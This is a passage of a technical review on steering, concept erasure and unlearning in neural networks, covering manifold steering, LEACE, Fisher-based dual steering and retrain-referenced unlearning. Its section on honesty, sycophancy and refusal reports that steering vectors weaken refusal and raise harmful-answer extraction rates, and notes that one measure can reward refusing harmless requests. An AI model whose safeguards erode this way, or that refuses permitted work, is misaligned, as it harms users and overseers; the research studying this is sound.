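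A transport map also does not specify the route between the start and the end. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) chooses among routes by finding the distribution over whole trajectories with the smallest KL divergence from a reference distribution.

### Distance along the surface of natural activations

The route an intervention takes matters because a model's activations occupy only part of the space available to them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) argues that steering should follow the manifold, the curve or surface on which natural activations lie. In its metric, the squared length of a small step dh is ‖dh‖² / (α·p(h) + β), where p(h) indicates how common activations near h are and α and β are constants. The same step therefore counts as longer where natural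 activations are sparse, so the shortest path bends to stay where they are dense.

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. If the loop were a circle with a radius of 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 1.95 long, compared with 2.69 along the circle, but its midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre, roughly as far from one day as from any other. When they steered along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day. Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order.

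They ran the same comparison on months, letters and ages. For each task, they first tested whether distances between activations matched distances between the model's natural output distributions. They then steered between every pair of values through 50 intermediate points and measured how far the outputs departed from natural ones.

| Task | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | Correlation with output distance: straight line | Departure from natural outputs: along the curve | Departure from natural outputs: straight line |
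|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight-line steering departed 2.8 times as far. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the curve of natural outputs. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve, with an R² between 0.47 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match is far from exact, particularly for ages, where the R² was 0.47.

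The approach also worked on surfaces. When the model had learned a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words from its prompt, steering along one axis of the grid barely changed the position on the other. In a small video model of a car in a valley, straight-line steering produced blurred cars between the two end positions, while steering along the manifold moved the car smoothly up the hill.

These results matter mainly for partial steering. Both methods start and end at the same activations and differ only in between, so a researcher who steers all the way to the end point gains nothing from the curve. The curves were also easy to fit because the tasks have an order or layout known in advance, whereas no such layout is given for toxicity or honesty.

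In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) apply the idea to erasure without assuming how activations are laid out. They train a small neural network to detect the concept, then compute which direction to move each activation to weaken the detection. They keep only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary, and limit each step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. Every eight rounds they train a new detector, because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. Across 119 settings with text and images, adding this procedure to INLP, LEACE and a nonlinear method consistently made the concept harder to detect, with little harm to other concepts.

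### Entangled concepts

A small total movement can still be harmful if its direction overlaps with that of another concept. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) analyze two concepts whose directions are unit vectors u and v with overlap r = uᵀv. An orthogonal projection that deletes v also deletes the part of u along v, leaving u with length √(1 − r²).

An oblique map can delete v and leave u intact, but only by stretching other vectors. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to v for which u = r·v + √(1 − r²)·w. If the map sends v to zero and u to itself, it must multiply the length of w by 1/√(1 − r²), so any unrelated content along w grows by the same factor.

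When r = 0.6, removing B orthogonally shrinks A to 0.8 of its length, and any linear map that removes B but leaves A unchanged must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1.25. When r = 0.95, A shrinks to 0.31 of its length, and the factor is at least 3.2. If A and B point in the same or opposite directions, no linear map can remove B and leave A unchanged.

Amplification is a practical problem for LEACE, whose projection is usually oblique. When early tests applied it at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. *LEACE* solved this by blending the oblique projection with an orthogonal one whenever the oblique projection increased the activations' total variance.

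Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case by training 30 small networks with A and B fixed in opposite directions. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. LEACE lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the reconstruction error for A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Training only the output for B to stay low reduced the AUROC to 0.504 and left the error for A unchanged.

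The second intervention is clearly better when judged by outputs. But in a larger set of 100 such networks, restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised detection from 0.505 to 0.815. The activations still encoded B, although the output no longer showed it. This is good evidence for measuring change in the activations when the aim is to remove a concept rather than suppress its output, although no linear edit could remove B in this geometry without damaging A.

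Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, describe a similar conflict in image generators. Unified Concept Editing, an earlier method, changes a matrix that turns representations of a prompt's concepts into activations. It minimises the sum of two squared errors, one measuring how far the unwanted concept lands from a harmless substitute and the other how far protected concepts move. Zhang and colleagues compare the solution to a best-fit line, which can minimise the total error without passing through any of the points. They prove that the edit must shift a protected concept by at least a fixed fraction of the shift in the unwanted one, and that this fraction grows with the overlap between the two.

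For example, if the protected concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the unwanted one is (0.6, 0.8), the least-squares optimum shifts the unwanted concept by 50 per cent of the required change and the protected ones by 30 and 40 per cent of it.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose forbidding any change to the protected concepts, much as AlphaEdit does for stored keys. In this example that rules out every edit, because the protected concepts span the plane. If only one concept is protected, and its representation overlaps the unwanted one by r, an edit is possible, but the smallest one is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be without protection, which is again a factor of 3.2 at r = 0.95.

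Concepts can also be correlated in the data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that shares chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether each patient has a chest tube. Patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a tube. Even if the activations reveal the diagnosis and nothing further about tubes, the average activation differs between patients with and without tubes, because more of those with tubes have a collapsed lung. LEACE removes that difference. The paper proves that LEACE must then either eliminate the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave tubes linearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

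They found such leakage in all four general vision models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also reports that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each task class. He and colleagues propose equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Their method deliberately keeps any information about tubes that the diagnosis itself implies.

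The same limitation may explain a result in the original BERT experiment. Before erasure, the profession classifier's rate of recognising people's actual professions differed by 0.198 between men and women. LEACE reduced this gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. The gap compares men and women within a profession, whereas the guarantee covers only the population as a whole.

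### Nonlinear readers, later layers and outputs

Even for the population as a whole, the guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, and only on the data used to fit the map. Suppose an activation is +2 or −2 when a concept is present and +1 or −1 when it is absent, with equal probability. Both averages are zero, so the concept is already linearly erased, but a classifier that takes the absolute value identifies it every time. Samanta and colleagues found a less artificial case when they trained their network's other outputs and the signal for B faded. A linear probe's score fell to 0.508, close to chance, while a classifier built from decision trees still scored 0.718. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding a small amount of noise reduced the tree classifier's score to 0.506.

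Methods that target nonlinear classifiers can reduce their accuracy to near chance, but this has been shown only for the classifiers tested. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erased biographies with three kinds of nonlinear classifier, which recover gender with 54.3 to 56.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.7 per cent for always guessing the majority. On another dataset, where guessing gives 50.1 per cent, one kind reaches 52.9 and another 57.3, so testing only the first would have underestimated how much information remained. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could carry a concept in encrypted form.

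The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so a concept that LEACE has erased at one layer can become linearly readable again at the next. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at the first layer, runs the altered activations through to the second, fits a new erasure map there, and continues to the last layer. Fitting all the maps on the unaltered model can fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

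Scrubbing also shows that the size of a change in the activations is only loosely related to its effect on outputs. In tests on several language models, part-of-speech information was erased from every layer. In LLaMA-7B, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Since both methods meet the erasure condition, this result favours LEACE, which moves the activations less. Yet in Pythia-12B, even LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

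Some of that loss is inevitable because a language model needs part-of-speech information, but the effect also depends on which layer is edited. Erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time changed the outputs only mildly up to layer 8, and accuracy fell most at layer 11. Linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers, so we can't predict an edit's effect on the output from how strongly the activations encode a concept, or from a guarantee that the concept was removed. Fisher-based steering tries to account for this by weighting each movement in the activations by its effect on the output probabilities.

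## The view that change should be measured in the output probabilities

People who use a language model see only its output, so some researchers hold that an internal change matters only as far as it alters the model's predictions. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, argue that two activations are equivalent if they lead to the same output distribution, however far apart they lie. A good measure should therefore assign them a distance of zero. Euclidean distance does not, because it gives equal weight to all 4,096 directions in the activations of a model like Llama 3.1 8B, even though most barely affect the output.

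Picozzi adds an argument similar to the rescaling objection to distances between weights. If an engineer multiplies a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undoes this in the next layer, the network computes the same function and gives the same output probabilities, but the Euclidean distances between its activations change. Probability distributions also have a natural metric, the Fisher metric. Chentsov's theorem shows that it is the only metric, up to an overall scale, that is unchanged by every transformation that preserves statistical information.

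Experiments confirm that a steering vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies the directions in which a small shift of the vector alters a model's behaviour most abruptly. These directions account for only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, and removing them typically shortens the vector by less than 3 per cent and barely changes its direction. But across 36 tests on three models, removing them reduced the behaviour's curvature along the vector by a median factor of four. The tests concern the behaviour being steered, so they do not show whether the original or the altered vector causes less off-target change.

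### Dual steering

Park and colleagues work at the last layer, where the link between activations and probabilities is simplest. Each token y has a fixed vector γ_y, its output embedding. For an activation λ at this layer, the token's score is λᵀγ_y, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A probe β assigns an activation λ the score βᵀλ, which (after adding a constant) gives the log-odds that a concept is present. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch, because a probe is a function that acts on activations, not an activation. Prices and quantities differ in the same way. Multiplying a list of prices by a list of quantities gives a total cost, but adding them gives a result that depends on whether goods are measured in grams or kilograms. Adding a probe to an activation makes sense only with a rule for converting one into the other,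 and ordinary steering assumes the Euclidean rule.

Dual steering instead looks for the activation that has the required probe score c and the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction:

minimise KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), subject to βᵀλ = c.

Let φ(λ) be the expected output embedding, the average of all the γ_y weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, no movement that keeps the probe score fixed can reduce the divergence, so the gradient must point along β. The solution λ̂ therefore satisfies

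φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

for some number t. Dual steering adds the probe to the expected embedding rather than to the activation.

Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.54, "mother" 0.06 and "friend" 0.40, and that their output embeddings are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe for gender points along (1, 0). The table compares the two methods when each steers the model until "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

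| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | Distance moved by λ | KL, original first | KL, steered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the probe to λ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 | **1.10** | 0.253 | **0.274** |
| Dual steering | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.21 | **0.221** | 0.306 |

Adding the probe to λ moves the activation less than dual steering does, but it makes "friend" more likely, even though the word is unrelated to the change of gender. Dual steering keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.40 because that probability is the second entry of the expected embedding, which the probe does not change.

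### What the theorem assumes

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering also minimises off-target change if the probabilities factorise. They divide the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". The probabilities factorise if every pair has the same odds, so that the probability of "mother" is the probability of "female" times that of "parent". The divergence then splits into two parts:

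KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ · KL(concept) + KL(off-target),

where m₀ is the total probability that the original model gives to the pairs. The probe score fixes the odds of the concept and m₀ belongs to the original model, so steering can reduce only the off-target part. In the example, dual steering reduces it to zero, while adding the probe to λ leaves it at 0.032.

When the steered model comes first, the concept term is weighted by the steered model's probability for the pairs. Moving probability from the pairs to "friend" then reduces the total, so adding the probe to λ can be optimal by this measure and still leak probability to unrelated words.

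The theorem also assumes that activations with the same probe score always have the same concept probability. Park and colleagues found that this was not strictly true. Dual-steered activations usually had a lower concept probability than natural activations with the same score.

### Union and intersection

The same difference appears when a researcher blends two contexts. Park and colleagues call KL(original ‖ steered) forward KL and KL(steered ‖ original) reverse KL. Each point on a straight line between two activations minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the two predictions, which favours outputs that are likely in both contexts. Each point on a straight line between the two expected embeddings minimises the forward version and gives a weighted average of the two distributions, which keeps outputs that are likely in either context.

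An experiment with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, compared two midpoints between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". At the midpoint between their activations, a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more probable than it was for either caption. At the midpoint between their expected embeddings, pictures of black dogs and of white dogs both remained likely. Someone who wants a blend may prefer the first result, so the case for forward KL depends on wanting to preserve whatever the original model was likely to output.

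### Results at the last layer

Park and colleagues steered the language model Gemma-3-4B to change the form of verbs and to replace English words with French ones. In one context that called for "maintain" or "operate", adding the probe to λ gave the unrelated word "to" considerable probability before the model reached "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering moved probability directly between the verb forms. When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs, adding the probe made a picture of a cat with a dog the best match partway through. With dual steering, the best match changed directly from pictures of cats to pictures of dogs.

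At equal concept probability, dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better than ordinary steering did. The gap narrowed when the probe was the difference between two mean activations, because ordinary steering then often kept the pairs' total probability constant. In those cases the off-target divergence was low under both methods, though ordinary steering could still reorder the unrelated tokens.

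In practice, dual steering takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves HΔλ = εβ. The scalar ε sets the step size, and H is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings under the current probabilities, which is also the Fisher matrix of the last layer. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", H contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. This change at first steers the model towards less certain predictions.

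### The pullback Fisher metric

Researchers usually steer at earlier layers, where the effect of a shift depends on all the layers that follow. Wang and colleagues extend the method to these layers with FishBack. Let h be the activation at the chosen layer and f the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ = f(h). The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each entry of λ changes with each entry of h, so a small shift δh moves λ by about Jδh. The divergence it causes is

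KL ≈ ½ (Jδh)ᵀH(Jδh) = ½ δhᵀGδh, where G = JᵀHJ.

G is the pullback Fisher metric. The same shift changes the probe score by βᵀJδh, which equals qᵀδh if q = Jᵀβ. To change the score by ρ with the least divergence is the problem from the two-number example, with G as the matrix of weights, and the solution is

δh = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

Replacing G with the identity gives a step along q, the Euclidean answer.

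*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared Fisher length of a small change in λ equals the variance of the resulting changes in token scores, with each token weighted by its current probability.

Wang and colleagues found that G is far from the identity. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 numbers in each activation, G's eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective number of directions was typically between three and six out of 4,096, based on an approximation that kept only the 50 largest eigenvalues.

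### The FishBack experiment

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to verbs, from forms like "run" to forms like "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered each context, taken from web text, until the new form had 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the probability assigned to the verb pairs. They then compared off-target KL at exactly the same concept probability.

The other methods were contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between two mean activations; ActAdd, which adds the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts; ITI, which uses probes on individual attention heads; ReFT, which learns a direction by training; and the affine map from *Representation Surgery*. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to FishBack's, so a number above 1 means FishBack's was usually lower. The figures for the two larger models cover only their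 early and middle layers.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with the identity in place of G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the best test of the metric, because the two versions share the same probe and procedure, while the other methods also differ from FishBack in how they find their direction. CAA, the simplest of these methods, still caused less off-target change than FishBack in about 30 per cent of cases on each model.

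The advantage over the identity version was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the larger models, layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues explain that a gain requires G to weight directions very differently and q to be spread across several of those directions. In the two-number example, a target that depended on d1 alone would have the same solution under the Euclidean and the weighted norm. At the deepest layers, G weighted directions more evenly, and the remaining gain was concentrated in cases where q had a large component in heavily weighted directions. In GPT-2 Small, however, the advantage persisted at the deepest layer tested, and the gain there was smaller when q had more of its length in heavily weighted directions. Wang and colleagues do not explain this.

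Using H at earlier layers without the Jacobian did no better than the identity on the larger models, and on GPT-2 Small it did worse at three of the four layers. The last layer's Fisher metric therefore helps little at earlier layers unless it accounts for the layers in between.

Two features of the experiment make the ratios less conclusive than they look. First, to make reliable progress, FishBack fixes the share of each step that points along q and uses the metric only to choose the rest, so it does not follow G⁻¹q exactly. Second, the comparisons include only cases in which both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68 to 75 per cent of its targets and the identity version only 23 to 36 per cent.

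A more serious problem is that the off-target score does not measure the leakage that motivated dual steering. Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the unrelated tokens to sum to one before comparing them. In the "father" example, "friend" is the only unrelated token, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and both methods get a perfect score of zero. Wang and colleagues accepted a context only if its three most likely tokens all came from the verb pairs and together held at least 70 per cent of the probability. This conflicts with their argument that the omission matters little because the verb pairs hold a small share of the probability.

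### Honesty, sycophancy and refusal

Verb forms are convenient because their pairs are easy to list. Picozzi applied the same metric to traits more relevant to AI safety, in small instruction-tuned models. For the same average change in the target, Euclidean steering caused 8 to 74 times as much off-target divergence as Fisher steering when reducing sycophancy, and 30 to 190 times as much when making the model prefer true statements about capital cities. Both targets are differences in the probability of chosen answers, so they test honesty only narrowly.

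The advantage extends beyond the prompt on which the step was calculated. Picozzi derived a single shift from four prompts, using G averaged over four reference prompts, and applied it to eight new prompts. In all 24 combinations of model, trait and strength, the shift moved the new prompts in the intended direction on average. It changed the model's continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean shift did.

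Refusal is harder to measure because no list of word pairs defines it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering vectors for other traits, such as self-awareness, can weaken refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers from 24.5 to 35.0 per cent. They searched for a component of the vector that they could remove to restore refusal while keeping the intended effect. Removing it lowered the rate to 15.7 per cent.

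Li and Kasneci's measure of lost refusal includes only the KL terms for a short list of tokens such as "I" and "cannot", because full KL would also penalise the changes that the steering is meant to cause. The measure would not count a refusal phrased without those tokens. The total can be negative when the steered model refuses more than the original, so minimising it rewards extra refusal. Li and Kasneci therefore need a separate constraint to prevent refusals of harmless requests. Choosing the list, like choosing Park and colleagues' pairs, requires a judgement about which outputs matter that KL divergence cannot provide.

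### Large steps and long answers

The formula with G is a second-order approximation, and it becomes less accurate as steps grow. Picozzi used it to predict how many times more off-target change a Euclidean step would cause than a Fisher step. The measured ratio averaged 92 per cent of the prediction for the smallest of three step sizes and 76 per cent for the largest. Larger steps may affect the accuracy of the direction less than that of the predicted change. In small artificial models, Wang and colleagues found that the Fisher direction remained almost identical to the exact optimum for steps far larger than those for which the approximation is guaranteed to hold. Recalculating G after each small step also helps keep the approximation accurate.

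FishBack and dual steering both measure change in the next token only, which creates another problem for longer answers. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over text that the steered model writes. One altered word can lead to a passage in which the steered and original models disagree much more. Entesari and colleagues prove that a Fisher penalty gives nearly the right gradient for whole responses of a fixed length if the steering is weak, but they don't guarantee this for strong steering.

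They tested the penalty on a model with 1.2 billion weights by adding a separate vector at each position of a response and adjusting the vectors to raise the score from a reward model. The table gives averages over 100 prompts, with KL measured on text from the unsteered model and summed over each response.

| Penalty | Reward | Length of the steering | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
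| Fisher | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| Estimated KL over the whole response | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by 71 per cent while shortening the steering by only 28 per cent, so it worked mostly by changing the steering's direction. The Euclidean penalty kept the model far closer to the original, but its reward was lower than the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered responses. The rewards differ too much to tell from the table which penalty would keep the model closer to the original at an equal reward. Penalising the estimated KL of the whole response worked worse than the Fisher approximation, even at limiting KL. Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that such estimates can be very noisy.

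### Directions that cost nothing

An output measure assigns zero distance to any movement that leaves the predictions unchanged. The formula therefore has a unique solution only if some other rule selects among these movements. Dual steering, FishBack and Picozzi's method do this by adding a small multiple of another metric, usually the identity, to G or H. Oozeer and colleagues describe this term as a structural part of the metric rather than a numerical convenience.

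The added term weakens the argument from coordinates. In Picozzi's calculations, the step is the same in any coordinates only if the added metric is transformed along with the activations. Resetting that metric to the identity in the new coordinates changes the step substantially. FishBack ties the size of the term to the eigenvalues of G, so the step no longer depends on the overall scale of the activations, but it still depends on other changes of coordinates. The method therefore still assumes Euclidean distance in the directions that affect the output least.

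A shift in activations that leaves the prediction for the next token unchanged may still alter a prediction several words later, because later tokens draw on earlier activations through attention. In a related case, Samanta and colleagues trained networks to stop signalling a concept, but the networks still encoded it, and changing one number brought much of the signal back.

### Computing cost

FishBack takes more computation than adding a fixed vector to an activation, because it calculates a new direction for each context. Adding a fixed vector takes almost none. For a model with 8 billion weights, finding the main directions of G takes about as much computation as 280 partial passes through the network, and each of the 30 steps adds about two more. Picozzi's shifts can be reused, which avoids most of this computation after the first calculation.

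Oozeer and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by training a small network to map activations to points whose distances match the differences between the model's outputs. They tested it on the weekday, month, letter and age tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used for steering along curves. Steering with the learned metric reliably produced the intended answer on all four tasks. The intermediate outputs stayed closer to natural ones than under the rival methods for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

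## The view that the right comparison is a model that never learned the material

Model editing, concept erasure and steering all compare the changed model with the original. Many unlearning researchers reject that comparison and want the changed model to resemble one trained from scratch without the deleted data. If a hospital has to delete a patient's records from a model, for example, the original is the wrong reference because it learned from those records. Similarly, designers of low-impact agents compare the world with one in which the agent did nothing.

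Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to follow the same distribution as retrained models, while approximate unlearning allows a gap. A common limit on the gap comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record affects a result much. Given two small numbers, ε and δ, the probability that unlearning produces a model in any given set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no property of the finished model can be more than about 1.105 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

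### When closeness to the original is a mistake

Suppose the forget set is an author's memoir, and a few articles in the retain set also mention the author's birthplace. The original model gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.9. A retrained model, which has only the articles to learn from, would give it 0.6. If one wrong answer takes the rest of the probability in each case, the KL divergence with the original first is

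0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. A penalty for leaving the original therefore charges 0.23 for correct forgetting and nothing for no forgetting at all. If an objective added the divergences from the two models with equal weight, each with the reference model first, its best answer would be 0.75, halfway between them. With nine times as much weight on the original, it would be 0.87.

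Forgetting too much is also an error by this standard. Pushing the probability down to 0.01 would put the model 2.09 nats from the retrained one, compared with 0.31 for the original. Both distances now take the retrained model as the first argument.

A retrained model can perform well even on the forget set. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, retrained an image classifier without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The retrained classifier correctly classified 95.6 per cent of the photographs left out, about the same as its 95.3 per cent on test photographs. An unlearning method that made the model fail on the left-out photographs would therefore not match the retrained model.

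In other cases the standard requires more forgetting than a developer might like. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that gets better at mathematics after being trained, without permission, on another model's reasoning traces. If the traces caused the improvement, the unlearned model has to lose that improvement, even on problems outside the forget set. A method that preserves the skill may be useful, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning.

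### Steepest descent towards an unknown model

Nobody has the retrained model when unlearning begins, or there would be no need to unlearn. Huang and colleagues nevertheless work out approximately what the best small step towards it would be. Let θ\* be the retrained weights and θₜ the current ones. Each step chooses new weights θ that

minimise KL(retrained ‖ new) + ρ(θₜ, θ)/α,

where ρ is a cost for moving and α sets the size of the step.

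On the forget set, the gradient of the divergence is approximately H_F(θₜ − θ\*), where H_F is the curvature matrix (the second derivatives) of the forget loss. The gap θₜ − θ\* is unknown, so Huang and colleagues assume that the current weights minimise the retain loss plus a weighted version of the forget loss, with weights that shrink to zero as unlearning proceeds. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel. This gives θₜ − θ\* ≈ −H_R⁻¹∇L_F, where H_R is the curvature of the retain loss and L_F is the weighted forget loss. The gradient of the divergence is then

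g = −H_F H_R⁻¹ ∇L_F.

Moving against g raises the forget loss, mainly by changing weights that matter a lot to the forget set and little to the retain set.

If ρ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the step is −αg plus an ordinary training step on the retain set, apart from factors for the relative size of the two sets. Huang and colleagues show that many earlier methods use only parts of this step. If ρ is instead the KL divergence between the current and new models on the retain set, it is approximately ½δᵀHδ for a small change δ, where H is the current curvature of the retain loss. The step is then proportional to −H⁻¹g, which is the weighted-norm solution with H in place of A. In the two-number example, where the curvatures are 9 and 1, a forgetting direction of (2, 1) remains (2, 1) under Euclidean distance and becomes (0.22, 1) under KL divergence.

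This penalty is measured from the current model, so it limits the size of each step but doesn't pull the model back toward the original. But the derivation also assumes that the original and retrained models give nearly the same outputs on the retain set, which is false for outputs about the author's birthplace.

Inverting H is impractical for a large network. Huang and colleagues approximate the result by taking a forgetting step, fine-tuning briefly on the retain set, and then moving the weights part of the way to where the fine-tuning ended. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and measured the divergence from a retrained model:

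| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Forget and retain losses together, Euclidean cost | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| With the retain-set KL cost | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| And with adaptive weights on forget examples | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| And with forgetting limited to selected weights | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| SalUn, an earlier method | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Changing the distance measure helped on CIFAR-10 but left the divergence unchanged on TinyImageNet, where nearly all the gain came from reweighting the forget examples. The full method is closer to retraining than SalUn is on both datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 result supports the choice of distance measure.

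*A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to models that keep learning between deletions. The reference is a model trained on everything learned so far except the deleted data. After a sequence of five learning tasks and two deletions on CIFAR-10, the paper's method ended 0.71 from this reference, compared with 0.82 for the next best method and 0.22 for joint retraining. Training could reuse only a small stored sample of the old data, which makes performance on the retain set harder to preserve.

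### What language-model methods hold fixed

Unlearning methods for language models combine a forget term with something that protects the retain set. In practice, the retain set is often a sample of text rather than all the remaining training data. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, lowers the probability of the forget text while continuing ordinary training on the retain text. Its forget term has no lower limit, so the method can keep lowering that probability until the model no longer works. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a bounded forget term based on the ratio of the new probability to the original one. *TULIP* (2026) describes NPO with the same retain loss as GradDiff.

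Another option is to replace the retain loss with KL divergence from the original model on the retain text. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls the version with the original model as the first argument the standard choice in gradient-based unlearning. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), from 2024, pushes a chosen layer's activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector, and penalises the squared Euclidean distance between that layer's activations on retain text and those of the original model.

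None of these safeguards uses the retrained model. If the retain text states the author's birthplace, lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the retain loss by 0.41 and the KL penalty by 0.23. Raising the probability above 0.9 would lower the retain loss. RMU's penalty depends on how far the activations move, whether or not the prediction changes.

### Spectral unlearning

All the safeguards above concern the objective. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the objective and change the norm that determines each step. Most language-model methods use AdamW, a standard training algorithm. Without its running averages and weight decay, AdamW takes the steepest step under the largest-entry norm, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

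Spectral unlearning uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. A transformer rescales activations to a standard length before multiplying them by most of its weight matrices. The spectral norm of a weight change therefore limits how much the matrix's output can change for any of these rescaled activations.

The steepest step can be found from the gradient's singular value decomposition, G = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ give the strength of the link between each pair. The step is proportional to −UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal.

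For example, let G have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that its strengths are 3 and 1. The sign-based step changes all four entries equally. It doubles the length of an input along (1, 1) and has no effect on one along (1, −1), so it uses only one of the two directions. The spectral step, UVᵀ, is the identity matrix here and affects every input equally. If each step is scaled to move the output for any input of length 1 by at most 1, the sign-based step lowers the objective by about 3, the Euclidean step by 3.33 and the spectral step by 4.

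The spectral norm treats every input direction alike, so it contains no information about what to retain, and the objective has to protect the retain set. By contrast, ROME's weighting by C and the KL divergence on the retain set both depend on the inputs the model is likely to receive.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The model learns these facts in a short fine-tuning run, so repeating the run without the forget set takes little compute and provides a retrained reference model. The scores below combine removal of memorised answers, privacy and general usefulness. In each pair, the first number is for AdamW and the second is for SOAP, the closest of three practical approximations to the spectral step.

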